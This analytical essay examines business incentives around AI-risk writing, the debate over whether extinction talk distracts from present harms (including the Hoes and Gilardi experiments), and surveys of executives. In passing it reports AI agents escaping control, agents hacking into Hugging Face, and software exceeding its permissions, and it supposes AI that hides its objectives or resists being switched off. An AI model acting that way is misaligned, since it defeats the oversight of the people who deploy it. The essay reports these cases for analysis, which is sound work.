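A consultancy with a new service needs clients who think they have the problem it solves. So its writers describe that problem, present it as urgent and recommend a way to deal with it. They do not need to deny other dangers, but articles about dangers the firm has no service for bring in little work.

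*Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) gives a general account of how such advice spreads. It defines a management fashion as a fairly short-lived shared belief that some technique is at the forefront of management progress. Consulting firms, management gurus, business publications and business schools compete to set the fashion. They must persuade managers that their company has a performance gap it must close, and that the technique is the most efficient way to close it. Some present careful research, while others try to "frighten managers" with the prospect of their own downfall if they ignore the gap.

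Abrahamson's main example is the quality circle, a group of workers who meet to discuss how to improve quality. By one estimate, 90% of Fortune 500 companies adopted quality circles in the early 1980s. A later survey found that more than 80% of the adopters had dropped them by 1987, and the number of articles about them rose and fell in the same years. So although AI governance may work, a surge of articles about it is poor evidence that it does.

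Deloitte (2026) followed this pattern closely when it announced expanded services for AI controls and assurance in August. It called the need "increasingly urgent", since 74% of companies planned to deploy AI agents within two years but only 21% reported having a mature governance model. The announcement presented both a performance gap and services to close it. The gap may well be real regardless of who points it out, since a company that gives agents access to its systems without deciding who supervises them has a problem.

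Some researchers think consultants sell relief from anxiety as well as techniques, and may have an interest in creating the anxiety. Ernst and Kieser (2002) named both roles in the title of a conference paper, *Consultants as Agents of Anxiety and Providers of Managerial Control*. Pemer and Werr (2013), in *The Uncertain Management Consulting Services Client*, noted that people often describe consultants as reducing uncertainty, but saw signs that their effect is more mixed.

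Sturdy (1997), in *The Consultancy Process*, objected that such accounts make managers look like passive victims of confident consultants. Sturdy studied IT strategy consultants and their clients in British financial services, and found managers who resisted the consultants and consultants who had anxieties of their own. In *Management fashion, academic fashion, and enduring truths* (1996), a reply to readers' comments, Abrahamson wrote that people who cheered the theory as an attack on unethical consultants had missed its main point. Managers follow fashions partly because competition and new technology give them real problems to solve.

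### What consultancies earn from AI

Consultancies seem to have much more to gain from AI adoption than from AI governance. BCG (2026) reported revenue of $14.4 billion for 2025, with more than 40% from services focused on AI and technology, and said that its AI services had grown by 25%. Bloomberg Government's *Boston Consulting Group Says AI Work Brought 25% of 2025 Revenue* (2026) reports that AI services also made up 25% of revenue, or about $3.6 billion. In an interview that BCG republished, Christoph Schweizer, who runs the firm, spoke of a near "infinite need" for help with rolling out AI.

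Accenture and Deloitte are about five times as large. *AI替代咨询师，为什么埃森哲收入还在涨？* ("AI is replacing consultants, so why is Accenture's revenue still rising?"; 王, 2026) reports that Accenture's revenue was about $74.2 billion in its 2026 financial year, and that more than 400 clients began their first advanced AI project with the firm that year. *Deloitte technology growth slows amid AI shift* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Deloitte's revenue reached $74.5 billion in the year to May 2026, although its technology consulting grew more slowly than before. Neither total shows how much clients paid for advice on AI risk.

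Gartner's forecasts suggest that the market for AI governance products is less than a thousandth the size of the market for AI services. In May, Gartner (2026) expected organisations worldwide to spend $585.5 billion on AI services in 2026. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) forecast $492 million for AI governance. By August, Gartner (2026) was putting governance platforms at $275 million, perhaps because it had defined them more narrowly.

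That ratio exaggerates the difference, because consultants also sell governance inside ordinary AI projects. 王 gives the example of a bank that wants an AI agent to answer customers. The demonstration is easy, but before the agent can access real accounts, somebody has to connect old databases, decide what it may read or change, set approval rules, keep records of its actions and arrange for staff to take over when something goes wrong. The bank might record all this as spending on AI adoption.

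Supervision can also bring in money every year, because people have to monitor an agent's output, adjust its permissions and deal with exceptions for as long as it runs. In its 2026 financial year, Accenture earned slightly more from managed services, in which it helps run clients' systems, than from consulting. Four years earlier, it had earned much less from managed services than from consulting. AI was only one cause of the change, but a risk that needs constant attention suits a firm that sells ongoing services.

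Consultancies also have a reason to look for new services. 王 describes an IBM project in which six people working with AI agents did what had taken a team of 30. In August 2026, clients were pressing Accenture and the Big Four to pass on some of the savings from AI, according to The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026). The Big Four have a lot at stake because consulting brings in almost half of global revenue at EY, KPMG and PwC and nearly two-thirds at Deloitte, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Four Firms Embrace AI to Revamp Corporate Service Offerings*.

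If advisers write about what they sell, most of their writing should promote adoption and treat risk as something to manage during it. Studies of consultancies' and accounting firms' reports have found roughly this. The prediction also fits Deloitte's announcement, in which the new controls are meant to help clients "confidently adopt, scale and govern AI".

The incentive to sell a remedy explains writing about extinction less well. A seller can present its product as a remedy for almost any danger, as Koshiyama did when he recommended AI governance, which his company sells, to CIOs worried about the end of civilisation. If this incentive can explain both his article and other firms' silence about extinction, it doesn't rule out much. It also doesn't easily explain IBM's article on superalignment, in which IBM called the available techniques "likely inadequate" for AI that is smarter than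 people.

Timing would provide a sharper test. If incentives shape what firms publish, a firm should write about a risk more often once it has a service for that risk. *Big Four weighing up new AI audit offerings*, published by the trade site Consultancy.uk in June 2025, described the Big Four as racing to sell checks on whether AI tools work. Articles about supervising agents multiplied in 2026, as this explanation predicts. But the laboratories' disclosures about rogue agents could have prompted both the services and the articles.

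### Protecting sales

Vendors may have a reason to dismiss the risk of extinction as well as to ignore it. If people think AI might escape human control, customers may delay a purchase and legislators may restrict the product. Calling the fear unrealistic could make both less likely.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, for example, has an obvious interest in keeping corporate customers calm. *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Cohere sells AI models to companies that want to train them on their own data without sharing it, and that Oracle and Nvidia had recently backed it. In a *Financial Times* interview in June 2023, Gomez said that spending all our time debating whether a superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity was "an absurd use of our time".

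But Gomez said there was "real room for regulation" and named two pressing dangers: fake accounts that flood social media with a political message, and chatbots that give medical advice without a doctor's oversight. Both are serious, though the first is mainly for social networks to address, and neither gives a bank an obvious reason to avoid Cohere.

Gomez took the same line in a letter to staff that November, writing that Cohere was not "distracted by fantastic stories about doomsdays and terminators", Bloomberg (2023) reported. He also criticised rivals' deals with cloud providers, so the remark about doomsday helped to distinguish Cohere from its competitors. Yet he may well have believed it, since he said the same thing to employees as to customers. He also had relevant expertise, as one of eight people who wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT,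 according to the Associated Press.

Fear of losing customers is not enough to keep companies quiet about extinction, since OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models to businesses and have both published stark warnings. Laboratories with the most advanced models may gain something from alarm that Cohere doesn't, but that is a separate claim about the laboratories and needs its own evidence.

### The charge of regulatory capture

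One explanation for warnings about extinction is that companies seek regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve an industry's interests rather than the public's. In October 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would prefer not to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction*, 2023).

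Large AI companies could plausibly welcome a rule that costs them money, as long as it hurts their rivals more. Suppose frightened legislators make every developer of advanced AI get a licence, and the tests and paperwork cost $10 million a year. A company with revenue in the billions would barely notice the expense, but a small firm might have to close, and volunteers who give a model away would have no revenue to pay with.

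Ng has interests too. He co-founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches people to use AI, and Coursera, whose guide to AI's dangers says AI will probably not conquer civilisation soon. Both businesses benefit if many people can build things with AI cheaply. Ng opposed licensing, but he said he supported "thoughtful regulation".

Geoffrey Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat, which didn't fit the idea of a conspiracy by big companies. At least one prominent person who warned of extinction was therefore not working for a big technology company, though companies could still be exploiting such warnings. Elon Musk answered that the risk came from giant supercomputer clusters, "not some startup in a garage". A licence that applied only above a very high level of computing power would spare most small firms, but Musk had recently started an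 AI company, so he wasn't neutral either.

If Ng is right, large technology companies should seek strict rules, but the record mostly contradicts this. A few weeks before Ng's interview, the computer scientist Stuart Russell made nearly the opposite complaint. He was quoted in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree* (Taylor, 2023) as saying that the technology industry had held up regulation for so long that officials were "running around like headless chickens". In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Ng also opposed it, siding with the kind of companies he had accused.

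This evidence does not rule out a weaker version of the charge. A company can oppose a bill that would expose it to lawsuits and support another that mainly burdens its competitors. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of doing both. Testing the weaker version would require estimating what each rule a company supports would cost that company and its smaller rivals. Amodei's proposal of September 2026 is a hard case because its limits would fall most heavily on the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, but could also stop anyone else from catching up.

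### Danger as an advertisement

Alarm might also help laboratories even if it leads to no new rules, by making their products seem more powerful. In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims and turns them into warnings. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term to an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta tells investors that its technology is extraordinarily good at making people buy things, so a critic who warns that Meta controls people's minds is repeating the company's best argument for investing.

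Vinsel mainly criticised the critics, who he thinks take their subjects from the companies. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a later essay, from 2024, in which he complains that academics study the newest "emerging" technologies when others are already doing harm. Vice applied the idea to AI in a podcast with Vinsel, suggesting that people who say a technology could ruin us all are often "selling something".

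Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, in *Creating certainty where there is none*, provide some support for the view that alarm and enthusiasm have a common basis. They closely read 31 texts by prominent commentators on technology, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release. They classed 13 as enthusiastic about AI and 10 as catastrophist, and chose the rest to represent critical or mixed positions. They found that such writing tends to present AI as an actor in its own right, which hides the people who build it, and that the writing's economic assumptions favour particular political interests. But a text can favour an interest that had no influence on how it was written.

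In October 2026 Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argued that AI companies need enormous investment, which investors will provide only for an extraordinarily powerful technology. In his view, nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation, and a machine that can do that "can surely handle some work emails".

Serazio accepts that the risks can be real, and he says the warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". Critics of the laboratories often leave out both concessions. His claim is about the effect of the warnings, so it doesn't require anyone to be lying. This makes it more believable, but also harder to disprove by pointing to people who are obviously sincere.

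Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". It's hard to see how resigning and publicly attacking one's employer could be one. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, then said publicly that the company had no plan yet, which a company would be unlikely to say in its marketing. These cases are good evidence that employees aren't raising the alarm on the marketing department's instructions. They don't refute Serazio, because investors could still conclude from a sincere warning that Anthropic's technology must be valuable.

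People who leave a laboratory can be sincere in their warnings and still be wrong about where AI is heading. They may also still gain attention, donations for a cause or book sales. Most people who speak about AI in public have some interest of this or another kind.

A more serious problem for the argument is that a product can be powerful and dangerous without being useful. A company that buys software for its accounts department wants it to follow instructions and get the sums right. If the seller says that the software may one day hide its objectives or resist being switched off, the buyer learns that it is capable but also that it could be unreliable.

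Alarm about AI can also cost a lab money, as Anthropic acknowledged when it warned investors about a public backlash. Serazio himself calls AI deeply unpopular, so it would be surprising if companies wanted to frighten people further.

If danger sells AI, companies should use it in their advertising. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The examples he describes include organising a book club and writing a child's fan letter. None of this resembles a warning about extinction. Perhaps consumers need reassurance while investors respond to danger, but then Anthropic's prospectus should have emphasised danger. Instead, it was more muted than the company's leaders had been elsewhere, though securities lawyers may have toned it down. The sales motive is clearest in the advertisements and the prospectus, and neither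 supports the strong version of the argument that companies talk about danger because it sells.

The timing fits an explanation from incentives somewhat better, since the warnings of September 2026 came while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares. But the warnings also followed a summer of fast progress and escaped agents, which gave honestly worried people more reason to worry. Leading researchers and executives had issued very similar warnings in March 2023, before most of the investment arrived.

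### Advice that managers can use

Business writers might concentrate on everyday risk without trying to influence anyone's view of extinction. A manager controls a budget, some staff and a set of contracts. Writers who want to be useful to managers cover dangers that these resources can reduce, such as an agent with too many permissions. They leave out extinction because a manager can do little about it, even if the writers themselves take it seriously.

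Abrahamson's theory allows for this, because fashion setters succeed by sensing what managers already want. Strang, David and Akhlaghpour go further in *Coevolution in Management Fashion*. Their computer model of fashion cycles treats consultants as having limited information, like companies, rather than as "rhetorical wizards", and both groups copy their best-performing peers. Copying could explain why McKinsey, BDO and Bain all tell managers, in nearly the same words, that they can't govern what they can't see.

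Beliefs and business interests may also align because people choose careers that suit their beliefs. Somebody who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone is less likely to start a company that sells it to banks, and more likely to join a safety team or a campaign. The people who run software companies would then tend to worry less about extinction, even if none of them had changed their opinions to suit the business. Gomez, who considers a takeover by superintelligent AI exceptionally improbable, may simply have a job that suits that view.

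If writers are serving their readers, those with no remedy to sell should make similar choices when writing for executives and investors. Annual reports help test this, because companies don't use them to sell AI governance. The 50 reports that the Maastricht researchers read closely contained plenty about lawsuits and competitors but nothing about dangerous AI capabilities. This suggests that writers' choices depend more on their readers than on having a remedy to sell, though securities law also pushes companies to focus on risks to their own business.

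The aim of serving readers better explains why business writing leaves out existential risk than why it dismisses it. It can't easily explain why Marketing AI Institute called existential fears "overblown", since a guide to everyday risks doesn't need an opinion on extinction. A writer who adds such an opinion either believes it or has some other reason to reassure the customer.

Managers also have more influence over extreme risks than most business articles suggest. A large company can ask an AI laboratory how outsiders test its models, write conditions into a contract or choose a more careful supplier. It can also support or oppose legislation through its trade association. One customer's decision would rarely matter much, but laboratories depend on corporate customers as a group. Writers who assume that managers can do nothing about extreme risks leave out these options, which managers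 may not think of on their own.

Abrahamson originally described consultancies and magazines as setting the fashion in management advice. *A Review of the Fads and Fashion Literature for the Digital Age* (Abrahamson and Piazza, 2020) points out that social media have since transformed how people in business look for new practices and how those practices spread. Coxon's post on X reached the public without going through a consultancy or a trade magazine. Clients who have read something like it may find an adviser who never mentions extinction out of touch, so even a writer who only wants to be useful might have to address it.

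Anthropic may soon provide a better test. It is moving into advisory work (Ward-Brennan, *Why consulting giants aren't quaking at Anthropic’s new AI venture*, 2026), so the same company will both warn the public about AI and advise businesses on using it. If its advisers don't mention extinction while Amodei keeps writing about it, the cause is probably a difference in audience rather than in beliefs. The advisers could be leaving it out to help clients or to sell to them. If they told clients not to worry about extinction, the wish to sell would be a much better explanation than the wish to help.

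## Experiments on whether talk of extinction crowds out everyday harms

Some people avoid discussing extinction because they think attention to existential AI risk takes attention or resources away from present harms. Vendors such as Cohere have made this distraction claim, and so have scholars and campaigners with no AI products to sell.

The claim that talk of extinction crowds out everyday harms means that those harms would get more attention if people talked less about extinction. Showing that extinction gets a lot of attention isn't enough to prove this. Suppose a newspaper's only AI coverage is ten articles a week about biased software and data leaks, and it then replaces five football reports with articles about extinction. Everyday harms fall from all of its AI coverage to two-thirds, but readers still get ten articles about them.

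The claim also has several versions, which need different evidence.

| Version | What extinction talk would have to reduce |
|---|---|
| Individual concern | How much people worry about present harms |
| Media attention | The space that news outlets give to present harms |
| Policy effort | The laws, officials' time and public money devoted to present harms |
| Company budgets | The money and staff time that companies spend on everyday AI risks |

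Talk of extinction can crowd out everyday harms in one sense but not another. For example, voters might worry about biased hiring software as much as ever while their parliament devotes its only AI debate to superintelligence.

### The argument for distraction

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in April 2024 that focusing on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, has called the extinction narrative a diversion used by people who invest heavily in AI companies. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) would rather start with the power of the technology giants, and want ethicists to work with the communities that AI already harms.

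The distraction argument returned with the warnings of September 2026. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) added that people who work in AI have mostly made wrong predictions, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. These are reasons to doubt their forecasts, but a forecast can be wrong without distracting people from everyday harms.

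Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned what critics say in the popular media into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards the future.
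- It leads politicians to legislate for future AI.

The second premise is that, if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the discussion of extinction and the rise in generative AI investment, which grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion at about the same time. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries also dominated policy debates, but usually by playing risks down. And more investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing bias from training data might do little to prevent an AI takeover.

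Their criticism shows that the argument lacks evidence, but its conclusion could still be true. One of the team, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI.

### Five headlines about catastrophe

The best evidence on individual concern comes from three online experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people through the survey platform Prolific, and each person took part in only one experiment. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, that May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

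Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into groups. One group saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another saw five about immediate risks, and a third saw five about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that all the groups' headlines would match in style.

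Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. For "capability", they rated how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so from the second experiment on they also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

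The table gives the effects of the extinction headlines, where a positive number means that the headlines raised the rating. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a study that tests many hypotheses will produce some low p-values by chance. Researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

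| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
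| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven effects on ratings of immediate risks were also positive, though only one was statistically significant. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate risks, those ratings should have fallen.

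The exception is the second experiment, in which the extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate risks by 0.42 points out of ten. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold, so the result is still some evidence of a drop. But in the third experiment, which was larger, the perceived impact rose slightly. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a small drop is still possible, but one of 0.42 is unlikely. The drop in the second experiment may have been due to chance, but the experiments also differed. The second included British participants and had each person rate one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while people in the third rated them all.

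Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Participants rated immediate risks as more likely, and AI as more capable of causing them, which is unsurprising when some of those harms are already happening. But they rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally. Somebody who thinks extinction is unlikely but terrible might still consider it the more important problem.

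In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that talk about distant dangers doesn't necessarily make people less alert to present ones. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had believed that such talk distracts from present harms, called the paper nice and admitted he had been wrong, although he had changed his mind more than a year before it came out.

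### Longer exposure and the reverse effect

Five headlines are few compared with the hundreds of warnings that someone who follows AI news may see over several years, and the hundredth warning could have a different effect from the fifth. The experiments can't show whether people would eventually tire of the whole subject, including everyday harms.

Comparing people who saw extinction headlines with people who saw none tests the effect of adding news about extinction. But the distraction claim is often that this news replaces other news, so that people read about extinction instead of bias. The fairest test of that claim compares people who saw extinction headlines with people who saw headlines about immediate risks.

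The second of those groups could also help show whether emphasis on everyday harms lowers concern about extinction. This question matters more for business writing, since so much of it concentrates on everyday harms. A manager who reads twenty articles about permissions and logs might conclude that loss of control is a problem for the IT department. Hoes and Gilardi don't estimate this reverse effect in their article, but they have published their data, so other researchers could calculate it. The two effects may differ, because a story about extinction may make AI in general look dangerous, while a story about a chatbot's silly mistakes may make AI look too incompetent to threaten anyone.

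People who attend a talk or debate hear more about AI risk than people who read five headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard University. One question was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, in the words of the 2023 statement. In earlier polls, 70% of US voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed. People who choose to attend such an event are unlikely to be typical of either group, so their reactions are a poor guide to how the public would respond.

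Public opinion may also have moved since Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Headlines that were alarming in early 2024 may have little effect on people who already believe them.

### Which messages make people act

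Campaigners want to know which warnings lead people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

Their method, maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages. They picked the message most likely and the message least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. A message scores well if people often pick it as the best and seldom as the worst, and scores about zero if they pick it equally often as best and worst.

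Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six. Mental health scored poorly largely because participants disliked one message, about an AI therapist that made somebody doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero.

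The test measured which messages people preferred, so it can't show whether any of them raised concern, or by how much. Some theme had to come last, even if all 18 messages would have persuaded people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues go too far when they conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public". The result also doesn't support the distraction claim, because finding a message about jobs more compelling than one about extinction doesn't make people less worried about either.

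Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the low score. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. These are plausible, but the researchers concede they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms operate when people hear about AI.

The team also has a campaigning interest. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which uses media and data to "create urgency and encourage action". Their co-authors come from Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. The researchers want to reduce catastrophic risk, and hope that public anger about jobs and children will lead to safety tests, audits and liability rules that also protect against catastrophe. They say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so the low score for existential risk went against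 their own experience. But the score also supports the strategy they recommend, and Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in a survey that June.

Their strategy uses concern about everyday harms to build support for measures against extinction, which is almost the opposite of what the distraction claim describes. They acknowledge that it could fail if politicians respond with something narrow, like an age limit for chatbots.

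Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women recorded their reactions as they listened to a script about AI risk. In late July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, the script instead described a real incident in which OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and warnings about future dangers no longer seemed like scaremongering to them.

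Both scripts covered present problems, such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, before turning to catastrophe. In these groups at least, hearing about everyday harms first didn't stop people from taking the larger danger seriously. But no group heard the subjects in the opposite order. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. The firm was looking for a persuasive case for regulation, and it gives no scores, so we can't tell how large the "sizable persuasive effect" was.

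### Space in the news

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes a crude form of the media version, in which every inch of newspaper space given to extinction leaves an inch less for plagiarism and water use. Alexander denies that companies warn about extinction to crowd out these topics, since their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This doesn't settle whether the coverage displaces anything, because sincere warnings take up space too.

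Newspapers have limited space and staff, so a reporter who spends September on an AI researcher's resignation can't spend it investigating a biased benefits system. Over time, though, AI coverage can grow, and interest in one danger may persuade an editor to hire someone who also covers the others.

Large studies of how people discuss AI are still fairly rare, according to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026). It cites Fast and Horvitz, who analysed 30 years of articles in *The New York Times* and found that concern about losing control of AI grew alongside hope for benefits such as better healthcare. They compared concern with hope, so their finding doesn't show what happened to coverage of present harms. Vicsek and colleagues found that three US newspapers wrote more about everyday uses and current effects than about speculative futures, so extinction probably hadn't dominated the news,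 at least in the articles they studied.

Google searches are a rough measure of public attention, since people search for whatever is in the news and often forget it a week later. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023 with the statement on extinction but stayed very low. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far more in August 2025, after news about the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" also rose, and searches for "AI extinction" rose slightly. The extinction statement evidently hadn't stopped people from noticing a present harm, and that harm may even have drawn some attention to extinction.

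### Laws and officials' time

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that catastrophic narratives already shape policy. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about "the risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. A year later, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has often warned about extreme risks, became chair of one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, the bill on the largest AI models.

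These examples show that people who worry about extinction have gained influence, but not that anyone did less about present harms as a result. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. Bareis and colleagues also claim that the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, through their ties to Vice President JD Vance, helped move existential risk to the centre of US policymaking. That is hard to accept, since they also call Andreessen an accelerationist, and Trippenbach and colleagues expect the Trump administration to favour faster AI development. The main part of Bareis and colleagues' article reviews 81 academic papers on existential risk and finds many speculative claims and little attention to politics or infrastructure. That is a fair criticism of the papers, but it isn't evidence about how legislators use their time.

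Swoboda and colleagues point to laws on present harms. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other false content in 2024. President Biden's 2023 executive order also covered bias, fraud and job losses, even though politicians were talking about extinction at the time. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued partly that it overlooked smaller, specialised models, which might prove just as disruptive. This looks more like the reverse effect, with a politician citing other risks as a reason to reject a law about catastrophic ones, though Newsom also worried about the burden on California's AI companies.

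Swoboda and colleagues also cite weaker, observational evidence from 2023. Google searches about AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew while extinction was in the news, and foundations continued to fund organisations that work on present harms. In August 2023, for example, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Two years earlier it had given the group $570,000 over five years. But interest in AI generally was growing after ChatGPT, so attention to bias might have risen more without the talk of extinction. Foundations may also take months to decide on a grant, so the August grant could reflect priorities set before the extinction statement.

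Talk of extinction could more plausibly crowd out everyday harms in policymaking than in people's minds, because a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, members of the UK's House of Lords called fears about human existence exaggerated and wrote that these must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. They were giving a warning and didn't measure whether this distraction had happened. Narayanan thinks that it hasn't, and that since Biden's executive order, campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work, despite their reluctance to cooperate.

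*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but says questions remain about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Survey experiments on the public could not answer those questions, because officials respond to lobbyists, budgets and elections as well as to what they read.

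### Managers and their budgets

Business commentary is written for people who can spend a company's money, and they may respond differently from the public. An experiment by Cuéllar and colleagues, from before ChatGPT, tested how information about AI regulation affected managers in the United States. Those who read about it attached more importance to ethical issues such as safety and bias but became less inclined to adopt AI, so a text can change managers' plans as well as their opinions. But the result can't be applied to warnings about extinction, because regulation can impose specific costs on a company and such warnings don't.

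People who already know a subject well may be harder to influence. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read articles about AI safety. Afterwards they were slightly more likely to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Executives who have sat through many presentations on AI may also be hard to influence, although most know much less about the technology.

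Experiments should measure what managers do as well as how worried they are, because worry and behaviour can diverge. In the October 2025 survey that SmarterArticles cites, more than half of the respondents thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, yet 85% of those who had used chatbots called them at least somewhat helpful. An experiment could randomly give each manager a briefing on extinction, everyday harms or an unrelated subject. The managers would then divide a fixed budget between AI projects, controls on bias and data leaks, and the company's other needs, and do it again a month later. The budget should include those other needs because a frightened manager might take money from marketing to pay for more controls on AI.

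Talk of extinction seems unlikely to divert money from everyday risks, since a retailer can buy hardly anything that would prevent extinction. It could more easily take up executives' time. If a board has half an hour for AI and spends 25 minutes on extinction, it has five minutes left for risks to the customer database. The same discussion might instead persuade the board to put AI on every agenda, which could leave more time for everyday risks.

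## Surveys of executives and their sponsors

Surveys differ widely on whether business leaders take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. In one poll, two in five chief executives thought AI could destroy humanity within ten years, while most later surveys found executives worrying about hackers, liability and software that exceeds its permissions. Executives may have changed their minds, but the pollsters also asked different questions, often on behalf of a company that sells a remedy.

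### The 42% poll of June 2023

The most alarming figure comes from a survey at a virtual summit for chief executives, held in June 2023 by Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a professor at Yale. Matt Egan reported for CNN that 42% of the 119 respondents said AI could destroy humanity in five to ten years. Sonnenfeld called the findings "pretty dark and alarming". Fortune (2023) reported that 34% thought this could happen within ten years and 8% in as little as five. The other 58% said it could never happen and that they were "not worried".

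The 42% amounts to about 50 people. They were guests at an invitation-only event, not a random sample of chief executives. They did include the heads of very large companies, such as Walmart and Coca-Cola. According to *Yale CEO Summit June 2023* (2023), the theme of the event was the reality behind AI's "Vague Threats, Hopes, and Hype", which would have put threats in their minds. The statement on extinction had also been in the news a few weeks earlier.

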